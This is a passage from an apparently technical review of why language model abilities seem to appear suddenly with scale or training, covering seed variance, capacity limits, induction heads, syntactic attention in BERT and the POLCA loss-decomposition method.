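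Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, separated storage from retention more directly. They trained language models on English and then on Spanish, with a penalty for changing a model's predictions on text it had generated earlier. The penalty largely prevented forgetting when the model had room for both languages. A model with 20 training tokens per parameter improved on Spanish without getting worse on English. A model with 6 million parameters and 17,000 tokens per parameter could not, so protecting old knowledge was not enough once the model's capacity was nearly full. Larger models forgot less at the same initial loss, but the penalty had a bigger effect than model size.

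By that measure, the small OLMo models were also close to full. Training on 210 billion tokens amounts to about 30,000 tokens per parameter for the 4M model, about 7,300 for the 20M model and only 45 for the 4B model. The small models may have lacked both spare capacity and the ability to retain rare examples. The evidence therefore supports a role for retention but does not rule out a role for storage.

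Neither result means that larger models always forget less. *CapTrack* (2026) tested models after further training for practical use and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities, though smaller models lost more of their ability to handle citations. Its findings concern established skills, so they do not contradict the results on rare tasks during pretraining.

Extra width can also fail to help. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trained networks on four hidden rules at once. Networks up to 4,096 wide or 12 layers deep fitted the training examples but stayed near chance on new ones within the tested budgets. Introducing the rules gradually let networks learn more of them. In another experiment in the paper, increasing the depth from two layers to six worked, but quadrupling the width did not.

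Huang and colleagues suggest that when a task is merely rare, raising its frequency may take fewer resources than training a larger model. In their OLMo setup, going from one example per batch to ten replaces only 36 more of the batch's 4.2 million tokens, and it moves the comparison task into the frequency range where models of all sizes followed the same path.

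## The same model trained from many random seeds

Most published scaling curves show one training run per model size, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds at each size. On several tasks the results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs that had learned the skill and another that hadn't.

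They conclude that such jumps are real, because each model either has the skill or lacks it, but that the probability of learning the skill rises gradually with model size. This contradicts the ideas that a skill becomes available at one particular size and that a continuous metric will always smooth out the jump.

### Training on 35 digits, testing on 40

In the main experiment, the models trained on adding numbers of 1 to 35 digits, with every length equally common. The researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers and scored the answers by exact match. The models wrote each answer from the last digit to the first, the order in which carries arise, and the numbers included hints that marked each digit's position. Earlier research had found that transformers with these aids can add numbers 10 to 15 digits longer than any in their training data.

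The researchers varied either the width, from 1 to 12 attention heads in each of 6 layers, or the depth, from 1 to 12 layers with 8 heads each. An attention head determines how much information each position takes from each earlier token. All models trained until they converged on the training lengths, so unfinished training does not explain why some failed at 40 digits.

All runs of the smallest models failed at 40 digits. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a low-scoring and a high-scoring cluster. At the largest sizes, most runs were in the high-scoring cluster.

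In a grammar task from the same paper, models can fit the same training data and still split into two groups. The models had to turn statements into questions, which they could learn to do by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. Both rules give the right question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", because the first auxiliary is also the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main auxiliary works, because moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The question examples in the training data fit both rules. A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary therefore scores about 100% on sentences like those in training and about 0% on sentences where the two rules give different questions.

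### Why one seed jumps and another rises steadily

The next table gives a made-up example with six model sizes. As the models get larger, the share of successful runs rises from 20% to 80%, and successful runs score higher. Failed runs always score 0.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Score of a successful run | Mean of all runs | Most common score | Seed A | Seed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
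| 1 | 20% | 40% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 32% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 44% | 60% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 56% | 70% | 39% | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| 5 | 68% | 80% | 54% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | 80% | 90% | 72% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Seed A succeeds only at the two largest sizes, so its curve jumps from 0% to 80%. Seed B succeeds at every size, so its curve rises by 10 points at each step. The most common score jumps from 0% to 70% at the step where the success rate passes one half, although the success rate rises by only 12 points at that step and the mean score by 13.

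If the results at different sizes are independent, about 31% of seeds show a single clean jump, 1% rise steadily, and 68% drop back to 0% at least once. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same seed number gives networks of different sizes unrelated starting values, so independence is a reasonable assumption. They suggest that this kind of chance also explains some of the BIG-bench curves that rise and fall as model size increases.

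They found one curve that jumped and one that rose steadily in a counting task, where models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers had to continue to 60. They searched hundreds of seeds for the curve with the highest breakthroughness, BIG-bench's measure of sudden gains, and the one with the highest linearity. These two curves are therefore extremes and don't show how common either shape is.

In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain size while the mean rose more gradually. The researchers also counted the runs that scored above 20% and averaged their scores. Both the count and the average rose gradually, except between 2 and 3 layers.

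On the counting task, the mean across all runs fell over some range of model sizes because a smaller share of runs succeeded. The average among successful runs did not fall. A U-shaped curve can therefore come from changes in the probability of success, without the opposing trends on easy and hard questions that Wu and Lo described.

### The highest loss on any token

To check whether exact match had created the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous metric. For each test problem, they took the highest loss on any token of the right answer, then averaged over problems:

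error = average over problems of max(−ln p₁, −ln p₂, …).

Here p₁ is the probability of the correct first token, p₂ is the probability of the correct second token given the correct first one, and so on. Like exact match, this score depends on the weakest part of the answer, but it has no cutoff.

The two clusters often remained, and were clearest when successes and failures were more evenly balanced. The metric alone therefore does not explain the bimodality.

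The highest token loss in an answer can still separate runs much more than the average loss does. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 at 40 of an answer's 41 positions and 0.01 at the other. The highest loss is 4.6 nats, but the average is 0.12. In a successful run with 0.99 at every position, both are 0.01. The addition result shows that runs differ sharply on their worst digit, but the difference in average loss may be less sharp.

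The training data also contained no numbers as long as 40 digits, so the 40-digit sums are not a subset of it. The choice of seed tends to matter more for such tests than for text like the training data, so the result is stronger evidence about how models generalize than about their loss on a rare part of the training data.

### First successes at three layers or two heads

The successful cluster appeared abruptly. With 1 or 2 layers, the runs formed a single group of failures. At 3 layers, some runs scored high and the rest stayed low. In the series that varied width, the same change came at 2 heads per layer. The researchers had considered that failing runs might instead improve gradually until some formed a separate group, but they did not see this.

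Zhao and colleagues interpret these points as the minimum capacity for the task, meaning enough layers and heads to carry out the procedure rather than the number of bits a model can store. The most common score jumped only at a larger size, where success had become the usual outcome. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably see that later jump and overestimate how large a model has to be.

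A result on the counting task also supports the idea of a structural minimum. One-layer models were nearly perfect at the training length, but all of them failed at twice that length, no matter how wide they were.

How abrupt the change looks depends on how far apart the tested sizes are. Going from 2 layers to 3 adds about 50% to the parameters in the layers, while going from 1 head to 2 roughly quadruples them, because it doubles the width. Experiments can also miss rare successes. If none of 200 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The measured minimum is therefore the smallest size at which training succeeds often enough to observe, and a smaller network might still be able to represent the solution.

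### Qwen2.5 models with new upper layers

Pretraining a large language model dozens of times would take too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues partly reinitialized pretrained models instead. They took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained all the parameters further on a mixture of news text and training questions for MMLU, with 80 random reinitializations per mixture.

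When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most of the 0.5B models scored close to 0% because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the models split into two clusters, one still near 0% and the other at or above the 25% expected from random guessing. With more than 20% MMLU data, all the 0.5B models scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5B models already did so at 10%. Increasing the share of MMLU data therefore had much the same effect as increasing the model's size.

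The loss on the MMLU answers was also bimodal for the 0.5B model at 10%. A test comparing the results with the closest single-peaked distribution rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). This result is better evidence than the addition task result that the loss on part of the training mixture can split into two clusters.

However, the runs shared most of their network. Before the replacement, the 0.5B model scored 39.5% on MMLU, so the experiment tests whether a model can recover an ability rather than whether it acquires one during pretraining. The seed could matter more or less if every layer started from random values. The researchers call for tests with models pretrained from scratch.

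The two clusters also differ mainly in whether the models produce a valid answer. In Du and colleagues' experiments, however, MMLU scores started at the level of random guessing and then rose, so random variation in whether a model learns the answer format doesn't explain the rise.

Training length also confounds the comparison between the two sizes, because the 0.5B models made two passes through the data and the 1.5B models made five. Some of the failed 0.5B runs might have succeeded with three more passes.

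An earlier version of the paper, with 20 seeds per condition, described the transition in the 1.5B model as more continuous because some of its runs used the right format on only some questions. The 2026 version reports two clusters for this model too, at lower shares of MMLU data. Evidently, it can be hard to tell two clusters from a broad spread with a few dozen runs.

### Ten full runs of each Pythia model

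*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine complete pretraining runs to the existing Pythia run at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the model's starting weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

Overall performance was stable across seeds. On four benchmarks where the models beat random guessing, only two of the 50 runs ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410M models whose training loss had spiked.

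Individual answers were much less stable. The researchers compared the answers of different runs using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training, which means two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time on questions with four options chosen about equally often. Benchmark averages can be nearly the same across seeds even when different runs succeed on different questions. For example, if each of 1,000 questions had an independent 40% chance of success, the average score would typically vary by only about 1.5 percentage points.

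Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used these runs to find when particular skills appear. They tested saved copies of each model on single prompts. In a copying task, for example, the prompt contained a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number. They counted the skill as present from the first saved copy that gave the missing number the highest probability.

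All ten runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters solved the copying task, but some of the smaller models never did. The larger models also solved it earlier on average, though the time varied from seed to seed. In one 410M run, the probability of the right number (a continuous metric) stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 between two saved copies 1,000 steps apart, or about 0.7% of the full run.

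If models learn a skill suddenly and at random times, results at any fixed step will be bimodal, because some runs already have the skill and others don't. A failed run may just need more training. That could explain the missing skills of the smaller Pythia models and the failed Qwen2.5 runs, but it fits the addition models less well because they had already converged on their training data.

*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post about the same study, notes that Pythia models of the same size ended with similar training losses even though their skills differed greatly. However, a single prompt is much narrower than a subset of the data. Baherwani and colleagues found that one model could learn to solve different prompts from the same task at different times, so its average loss on the task would fall more gradually.

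### Copying attention patterns into an earlier model

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the saved copies just before and just after a jump. For one attention head at a time, they ran the prompt through the later copy and recorded how much each position attended to each other position. They then inserted this attention pattern into the same head of the earlier copy and left everything else unchanged, so the head still used the earlier copy's parameters to process the information from those positions.

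They ranked the heads by how much each one's pattern raised the probability of the right token, then combined the patterns of the best ones, up to 16 heads, which recovered most of the gain. The copying task required two kinds of head, one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the number to copy. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* reports that patterns from two heads were enough for most of the improvement. The earlier copy had therefore already learned most of the necessary processing but did not yet attend to the right tokens.

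The method gave similar results on three other tasks: completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list and choosing the right person's name at the end of a sentence. In the last task, the attention head shown in the paper attended mostly to "John" at first and to the correct answer, "Mary", after the jump.

The test is favourable to the attention explanation because the researchers chose the heads on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, and because in a copying task, a pattern that points to the right number nearly determines the answer. Other prompts provide a partial check. Across seven of the 410M runs, the most important heads for different copying prompts overlapped on average 4.7 times as much as random selections would, though the ratio was only 1.4 in one run.

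Natural text has no known correct attention pattern, so the researchers also trained models on artificial data. In one task, the input was 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits was the parity of three input bits. The model learned the output bits one at a time, each with a sudden drop in loss, in an order that varied with the seed. Two heads began to attend to the right input bits just as the loss on one output bit dropped.

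The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the input bits. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits out of 16, compared with 560 ways to choose 3. With 8 bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it solved the task in fewer than 1,000 when the researchers pushed its attention towards the right positions. In a second task, the model had to find three neighbouring cells in a sequence. It learned more slowly on longer sequences, but the same kind of help removed the delay. Both results indicate that finding the pattern was the main obstacle.

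### What chance implies for explanations based on capacity

If 20% of the runs at some size learn a task, models of that size have enough capacity for it, so a lack of total capacity can't explain why the other 80% fail. Capacity can still set a minimum size, as it seems to in the counting task, where smaller models have too few layers. Above that minimum, the outcome also depends on whether training finds the solution.

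A larger model can be more likely to learn a skill even when the skill doesn't need the extra storage. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head searches separately for a useful pattern, so adding heads raises the chance that at least one finds it. If each head has a 10% chance, at least one of 8 heads finds the pattern in 57% of runs, and at least one of 16 in 81%. In their artificial tasks, adding heads generally helped more than making each head larger, until the heads became too small to hold the necessary information. Adding layers sometimes hurt, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the parity task that a one-layer model could solve. Their Pythia experiments cover only simple skills in models below 1 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether this explanation holds for harder skills or larger models.

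Competition for capacity may make the outcome depend on chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete in smaller models, and that the starting values and the order of the data influence which ones the model learns. The earlier knapsack example with an indivisible skill shows why this could happen near a threshold. At a capacity of 11,000 units, the overall loss is 1.0535 without the skill and 1.0541 with it, so close that chance could decide whether the model learns it. At 8,000 units, learning the skill would raise the loss by about 0.07, so chance should matter less.

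Whether this produces two clusters of scores also depends on the kind of subset. If a model learned or missed each biography fact independently, random differences would nearly average out over 6.4 million facts, and every run would get almost the same score. Two clusters would require something that all the facts depend on, such as the attention patterns that connect a name to its attributes. The three-seed averages for the 70M biography models can't show whether the scores clustered, because a mean of 27.5% could come from three similar runs or from one success and two failures.

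*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* warns in its ICML 2026 summary against using a single model to judge what models of its size can do. A jump in a single-run curve is therefore weak evidence for a capacity threshold, even if the metric is continuous and the model has really changed.

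## Sudden learning inside one smooth training run

Sudden gains also occur within a single training run, where the model's size stays the same. Two well-known sudden changes were large enough to show in the overall loss. More recently, researchers have looked for smaller ones by splitting the loss into parts.

### Induction heads

The pattern-copying components that Olsson and colleagues studied are attention heads called induction heads. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head attends to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

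The researchers measured how much models benefit from earlier text by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats, and it then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. For large models, this window was only 1–2% of training, although it covers a doubling on a logarithmic axis. A difference of 0.4 nats means the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

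The change left a visible bump in the overall loss because it affected so much of the data. The models read up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so more than 99% of positions come after the 50th, and most texts repeat names and phrases. However, predictions for some tokens got worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the model got better at completing "Dursleys" but became less likely to predict "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

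The shared timing doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. In the smaller models, the change came at 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate rose until 1.5 billion, so the training schedule could have contributed. The researchers changed the architecture and kept the schedule the same. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing the current token with a "key" from each one. In a one-layer model, that key contains information only about the token at its own position, so the head can't pick out a token because it followed an earlier "Mrs". When the researchers let each key include information about the preceding token, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement, which they otherwise never did, and two-layer models showed it earlier.

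In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all the benefit of earlier text, which is strong evidence that the heads cause this benefit in those models. For larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the researchers had no removal experiments and only about 15 saved copies per run. They suggest that large models may be learning at this point in training to combine attention layers in general, which would produce other mechanisms along with induction heads.

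### Syntactic attention in BERT

BERT is a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained standard-size BERT models with three random seeds. In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, well after the learning rate had stopped rising.

The researchers linked this drop to syntactic attention, in which particular heads connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. For each type of relation, they chose the head that identified it best, then measured how often a word's strongest connection was to the word it grammatically depends on. This score rose almost entirely within a brief window at the start of the loss drop, then levelled off while the loss kept falling.

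Grammatical ability improved suddenly soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues measured it using BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. In one pair, the model should give a higher probability to "These patients do respect themselves" than to the same sentence with "himself".

Accuracy on such pairs is a pass-or-fail score, so the researchers also calculated

p / (p + q),

where p is the model's probability for the acceptable version and q is its probability for the other one. The jump remained. It also remained when they plotted the results against the distance the parameters had moved instead of the number of steps, so a burst of unusually large updates doesn't explain it.

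This continuous metric can still exaggerate a change. If the log-probability advantage of the right sentence rises from −2 to 2 nats, the metric rises from 12% to 88%, and further gains barely increase it. Plotting the advantage itself would be a stricter test. But the published curve is an average over many kinds of sentence, so a jump means many pairs improved at about the same time.

To test causation, Chen and colleagues added a loss term that either penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words during training. The following table gives the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

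| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words (nats) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

A permanent penalty on syntactic attention removed the sudden grammatical gain, but accuracy stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing. Syntactic attention therefore seems necessary for the jump but not for all grammatical ability. Rewarding syntactic attention left BLiMP accuracy unchanged and made the loss much worse. Among 25 public BERT models trained from different seeds, the strength of syntactic attention was unrelated to grammatical accuracy. This is consistent with a threshold that all ordinary runs pass, beyond which stronger syntactic attention doesn't improve grammatical accuracy.

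The penalty may have affected more than grammar, because grammatically related words are often close together and useful for other predictions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a closely related structure could be the real cause. They also changed the time at which syntactic attention formed, and the grammatical gain still came after it.

The models with a permanent penalty also show that loss can fall smoothly while an ability improves in jumps. Their loss began to fall at about 6,000 steps and then declined gradually. Over the same period, their ability to fill in a missing word in a short fragment improved in separate jumps, first for the longer fragments and then for the shorter ones. In ordinary BERT, fragments of all lengths improved together and the loss dropped steeply. Chen and colleagues caution that some jumps in ordinary BERT may only look simultaneous because copies of the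 model were saved less often at that stage.

### How POLCA divides the loss

In both cases, the researchers knew which ability to look for. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, wanted to find groups of examples that improve together without choosing a skill first. They could have grouped tokens by their loss curves, but a token that needs several skills may improve at several times, like the polygenic tokens of Michaud and colleagues. Their method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), therefore divides each token's loss into parts before grouping the tokens. It has three steps:

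1. **Choose directions.** The parameters of a network can be treated as a point in a space with millions of dimensions, and training moves that point. At regular intervals, the researchers find the direction in which the slope of the loss changes fastest. Mathematically, this is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Each new direction has to be perpendicular to those already chosen.
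2. **Assign loss changes.** For each token and direction, they estimate how much the movement along that direction changed the token's loss.
3. **Cluster the histories.** For each direction separately, an algorithm groups tokens whose estimated losses changed in similar ways over training. A token can therefore belong to different groups in different directions.

The estimate in the second step is

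change ≈ (b·g)(b·Δθ) + a correction for curvature,

where b is the direction, g is the gradient of the token's loss, and Δθ is the change in the parameters between two saved copies. Suppose that moving one unit along b would lower a token's loss by 2 nats, and the network moves 0.05 units. The estimated change is then a fall of 0.1 nats. The running total of these changes is the token's projected loss along b.

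Before clustering, the researchers drop every direction along which the average projected loss rises over training. For each remaining direction, they drop the tokens whose projected loss rises. They also discard tokens that the clustering algorithm marks as outliers.

### Carries in addition and phrases in English

Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. They tracked its loss on 5,000 answer digits and used 50 directions. They knew the position of each digit and whether it received a carry from the column to its right, so they could compare the clusters with known skills.

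Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but not by whether they involved a carry. With POLCA, one cluster from the first direction contained digits in the thousands place, and one from the second contained mostly digits with a carry. The next table compares POLCA with other ways of dividing the loss. The last column counts what the researchers call hidden breakthroughs, which are clusters whose curves bend most sharply, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off.

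| What the researchers clustered | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss changes assigned to single parameters | 79% | 1.9% |
| Projected loss, random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| Projected loss, POLCA's directions | 97% | 35.5% |

If the digits are random, about 47% of tens and hundreds digits receive a carry, so the 51% from ordinary loss curves reflects hardly any separation. POLCA's purest cluster contained 74% of the carry digits left after the algorithm removed outliers.

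The English model had 40 million parameters and trained on Wikipedia. The researchers followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions and dropped four because the average projected loss rose. They labeled each cluster by the parts of speech of its tokens and of the three tokens before them. Of the remaining 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster in which one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of the cluster at some position. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". Clusters of ordinary loss curves showed sudden changes only very early in training.

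### Can selection create a breakthrough?

Choosing examples by the shape of their loss curves can produce a sudden drop from noise alone. Suppose researchers measure the loss on 10,000 tokens ten times during training. The true losses never change, but each measurement varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The researchers then select the 10% of tokens whose average loss fell most between the first five measurements and the last five. The average loss of this group is roughly flat for the first five measurements, drops by about 0.55 nats at the sixth, and is roughly flat after that.

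POLCA selects for a jump less directly, by keeping only the directions and tokens for which the projected loss falls. In each direction it dropped an average of 47% of the arithmetic tokens and 53% of the English ones. That is close to the half it would drop if movement in that direction raised or lowered each token's loss at random. Because only tokens with falling loss remain, their average loss has to fall, whatever the model has learned.

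In the formula, the movement b·Δθ is the same for every token, so when the network moves quickly along b, all tokens with a gradient in that direction change together. Tokens whose gradients along b have opposite signs have mirror-image curves. Kangaslahti and colleagues found two such clusters in English, the renaming phrases and similar phrases such as list items. Synchronized changes are therefore weak evidence that tokens share a skill.

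The paper's test for a hidden breakthrough is also too easy to pass, because every curve has a sharpest bend. If a curve is only steady noise over 10,000 steps, the bend is equally likely to be anywhere, so its average position across a cluster of such curves is about step 5,000, and the cluster counts as a breakthrough. The paper's formula also picks the point where a falling curve levels off, not where it starts to fall.

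POLCA's procedure rarely finds late breakthroughs along random directions, so it doesn't produce them from just any direction. But a network moves little along a typical random direction, so this comparison doesn't show what bursts of movement alone would produce.

The grouping of carries is more convincing. The carry labels come from the arithmetic, not from the curves, and a random group of 150 digits, the smallest cluster allowed, would usually contain between 39% and 55% carries, so chance can't explain 97%. The 97% may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the clustering settings and the type of direction based on how well they performed on this task. Random directions also reached 90%, so separating carry digits doesn't require finding a special direction for carrying.

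For English, the researchers chose the labels after seeing the clusters and refined them by hand using the ten examples nearest each cluster's centre. A useful comparison would be how often random groups of tokens receive a simple label.

Several further checks would help exclude selection as the cause of the late jumps:

- Researchers could form clusters using half of the examples, describe each group in words, and test every matching example in the other half, including those the procedure would have dropped.
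- They could keep the network's real movement along each direction but shuffle each token's gradients over time. Running the whole procedure on these curves would show how many breakthroughs come from bursts of movement alone.
- They could train from a second seed and see whether the same examples still change together, even if they do so at a different time.
- They could block movement along the direction linked to carrying and see whether the model learns carries later than other digits.

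Kangaslahti and colleagues report none of these checks. Even if the late jumps passed them all, they would involve only one part of a token's loss. A fall of 1 nat along one direction can coincide with a rise of 0.9 nats along others, and 50 directions are a tiny fraction of the 9 million available. The ordinary loss on the carry clusters declined smoothly, so POLCA does not show an abrupt gain on that subset.

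### Training steps and model size

A network that fails at step 20,000 and succeeds at step 30,000 has the same number of parameters at both times, so it was already large enough and the delay must come from how it learns. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports that models learned features for intermediate steps of a computation before their task loss fell at all, and that removing these features harmed performance. Gopalani and Hu found in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* that small transformers often learn part of the solution while their performance is still flat.

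Induction heads show how much the two kinds of curve can differ. After the jump, earlier text reduced the loss by about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters. The larger model still had a lower loss, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a passage. The one-layer models failed at every stage of training because they had no way to connect neighbouring tokens, not because they lacked storage. A change to the architecture that added only one parameter per attention head fixed this.

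When models of different sizes learn a skill at different times, the result can also look like a size threshold. Suppose a small model learns a skill at step 60,000 and a larger one learns it at step 40,000. If training stops at step 50,000, only the larger model has the skill. If training continues to step 100,000, both have it. But if the small model lacks capacity, its loss on the skill should stay flat however long it trains, as accuracy on the biographies did after 3,000 exposures.

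A sudden drop in a subset's final loss as model size increases also doesn't imply sudden learning during training. A large model might learn the subset gradually, while every model below some size never learns it. The large model's training curve on that subset would be smooth, but the final loss would still drop suddenly with model size.

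## What the cases share, and which tests tell the explanations apart

A jump across model sizes could come from a metric artifact, an indivisible skill, capacity allocation, chance variation across seeds or too little training. Most experiments can exclude only one or two of these five explanations.

### The main cases side by side

A larger model differs from a smaller one in many ways besides capacity, so the last column of the next table covers only changes in competition for capacity at a fixed model size.

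| Case | Scale axis | Choice of subset | Metric | Seeds | Jump in a continuous metric? | Competition for capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic | Parameters | Task, in advance | Exact match | 1 per size | No, edit distance improves gradually | Unchanged |
| MMLU near a pretraining loss of 2.2 | Pretraining loss | Benchmark, in advance | Accuracy, probability of right option | 1 per size | A bend, then a gradual rise | Unchanged |
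| Sparse parity | Width, data, steps | Task, by design | Loss | 1 for the data series | Yes | Unchanged |
| Single tokens in Pythia | Parameters | By the shape of their curves | Loss | 1 per size | Yes, on some tokens | Unchanged |
| Biographies in web text | Parameters, mixing ratio | Invented, in advance | Exact match, loss | 3 for part of the 70M series | Yes | Changed through mixing ratio and number of people |
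| Comparison task in OLMo | Parameters, frequency | Invented, in advance | Loss | No spread across seeds given | Partly, small models level off at different losses | Changed through frequency |
| 40-digit addition | Layers or heads | In advance, longer than training examples | Exact match, highest token loss | 200 per size | Yes, two clusters | Unchanged |
| MMLU in Qwen2.5 | Share of MMLU, parameters | Benchmark, in advance | Accuracy, loss | 80 per mixture | Yes, two clusters | Changed through mixing ratio |
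| Grammar in BERT | Steps | Benchmark, in advance | Accuracy, relative probability | 3 | Yes | Unchanged |
| Copying in Pythia | Steps | Single prompts, in advance | Probability of right token | 10 per size | Yes | Unchanged |
| POLCA clusters | Steps | By the shape of their curves | Projected loss | 1 | Only in one part of the loss | Unchanged |

When the jump appears in a continuous metric, the subset of data is usually narrow, such as a set of equally frequent facts, one procedure or a single token. Losses on broad domains such as code fell smoothly.

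The biography experiment comes closest to a full test of capacity allocation, but it used few seeds. The Qwen2.5 experiment combined many seeds with several mixtures, but its models kept most of their pretrained parameters. No experiment in the table trained models from scratch with many seeds while changing the competing text.

### Predictions for seven tests

In the next table, an indivisible skill is one that models below some size can't represent at all. If a small model could represent the skill but uses its capacity for other text, the explanation is listed as capacity allocation.

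| Test | Metric artifact | Indivisible skill | Capacity allocation | Chance across seeds | Too little training | What the test separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on a subset fixed in advance | Falls gradually | Flat, then drops | Flat, then drops | Jumps in single runs | High in small models | Metric artifact from the rest |
| More sizes near the jump | Loss stays smooth | One step | A ramp as wide as the subset's storage needs | Results alternate between high and low | Threshold where models learn just in time | A step from a ramp, if the subset is large |
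| Many seeds | One cluster | One cluster of failures below the minimum size | One cluster for many facts, perhaps two for one skill | Two clusters, with gradually shifting shares | Two clusters if learning is sudden | Chance from the rest, but only if there is one cluster |
| Much longer training | Further gradual gains | No gain below the minimum size | Little or no gain | Most failures remain | Small models catch up | Too little training from the rest |
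| Higher mixing ratio at fixed size | Loss falls gradually | No gain below the minimum size | Jump at a predictable ratio | More runs may succeed | Gain from extra exposures | Very little, since three explanations allow a sudden gain |
| Less competing text, same exposures | Little change | No gain below the minimum size | Gain | Little change, unless competition affects the odds | Little or no gain | Capacity allocation from too little training |
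| Loss on competing text | No stall | No stall, unless the skill displaces other text | Stalls or rises as the subset improves | Same in successful and failed runs | No stall | Capacity allocation from the rest, if the effect is measurable |

### Loss, finer steps in size and more seeds

Measuring the loss can rule out a metric artifact, but the other four explanations all allow a real drop in loss. Researchers have to choose the subset before they see the loss curves, because selecting examples by their curves can make noise look like a drop. A split can also be visible in the loss but not in accuracy. When MMLU made up 5% of the training mixture, most of the smaller Qwen2.5 models scored close to 0%, yet Zhao and colleagues found separate clusters in the models' losses.

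More model sizes near a jump would help to distinguish a step from a ramp. Eight extra sizes between 160 and 410 million parameters would make each model about 11% larger than the one before. But at 2 bits per parameter, 320,000 biographies need only 7.5 million parameters, or 5% of the 160-million-parameter model. An optimal learner could therefore go from knowing none of them to knowing all of them between two neighbouring sizes, just as a model might when learning an indivisible skill.

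To distinguish the two, researchers could quadruple the number of people and keep each person's frequency the same. An optimal learner's ramp would become four times as wide, about 20% of the model's size, and begin at a somewhat smaller model size because the extra biographies replace some web text. A model would still learn an indivisible skill in one step.

If chance decides whether a run succeeds, the results from many seeds should form two clusters, with the share of runs in each shifting gradually with model size. The biography runs with 70 million parameters show no sign of this. At a mixing ratio of 0.35, Gu and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 27.5% across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. One success and two complete failures with the same mean would have a standard deviation of at least 39 points. The three runs had therefore learned a similar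 number of facts, as expected if random differences average out over many separate facts. The spread was also about 3 points at ratios of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45.

Scores can form two clusters even when a model is not close to the smallest size that can learn a skill. Zhao and colleagues found that three-layer models trained to turn statements into questions formed one group, scoring around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The six-layer models followed a rule consistently, but in some seeds it was the wrong rule.

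The split can also appear only in the subset. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the distribution of training loss across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, while the losses on MMLU answers formed clusters.

### Longer training and a changed mixture

If a small model lags only because it has had too little training, it should eventually catch up. The best evidence against this explanation is that the 70-million-parameter biography model at a mixing ratio of 0.2 was still near chance after about 3,000 exposures to each person. The corresponding 410-million-parameter model had only about 200 exposures in its longest run, so the evidence at that size is weaker.

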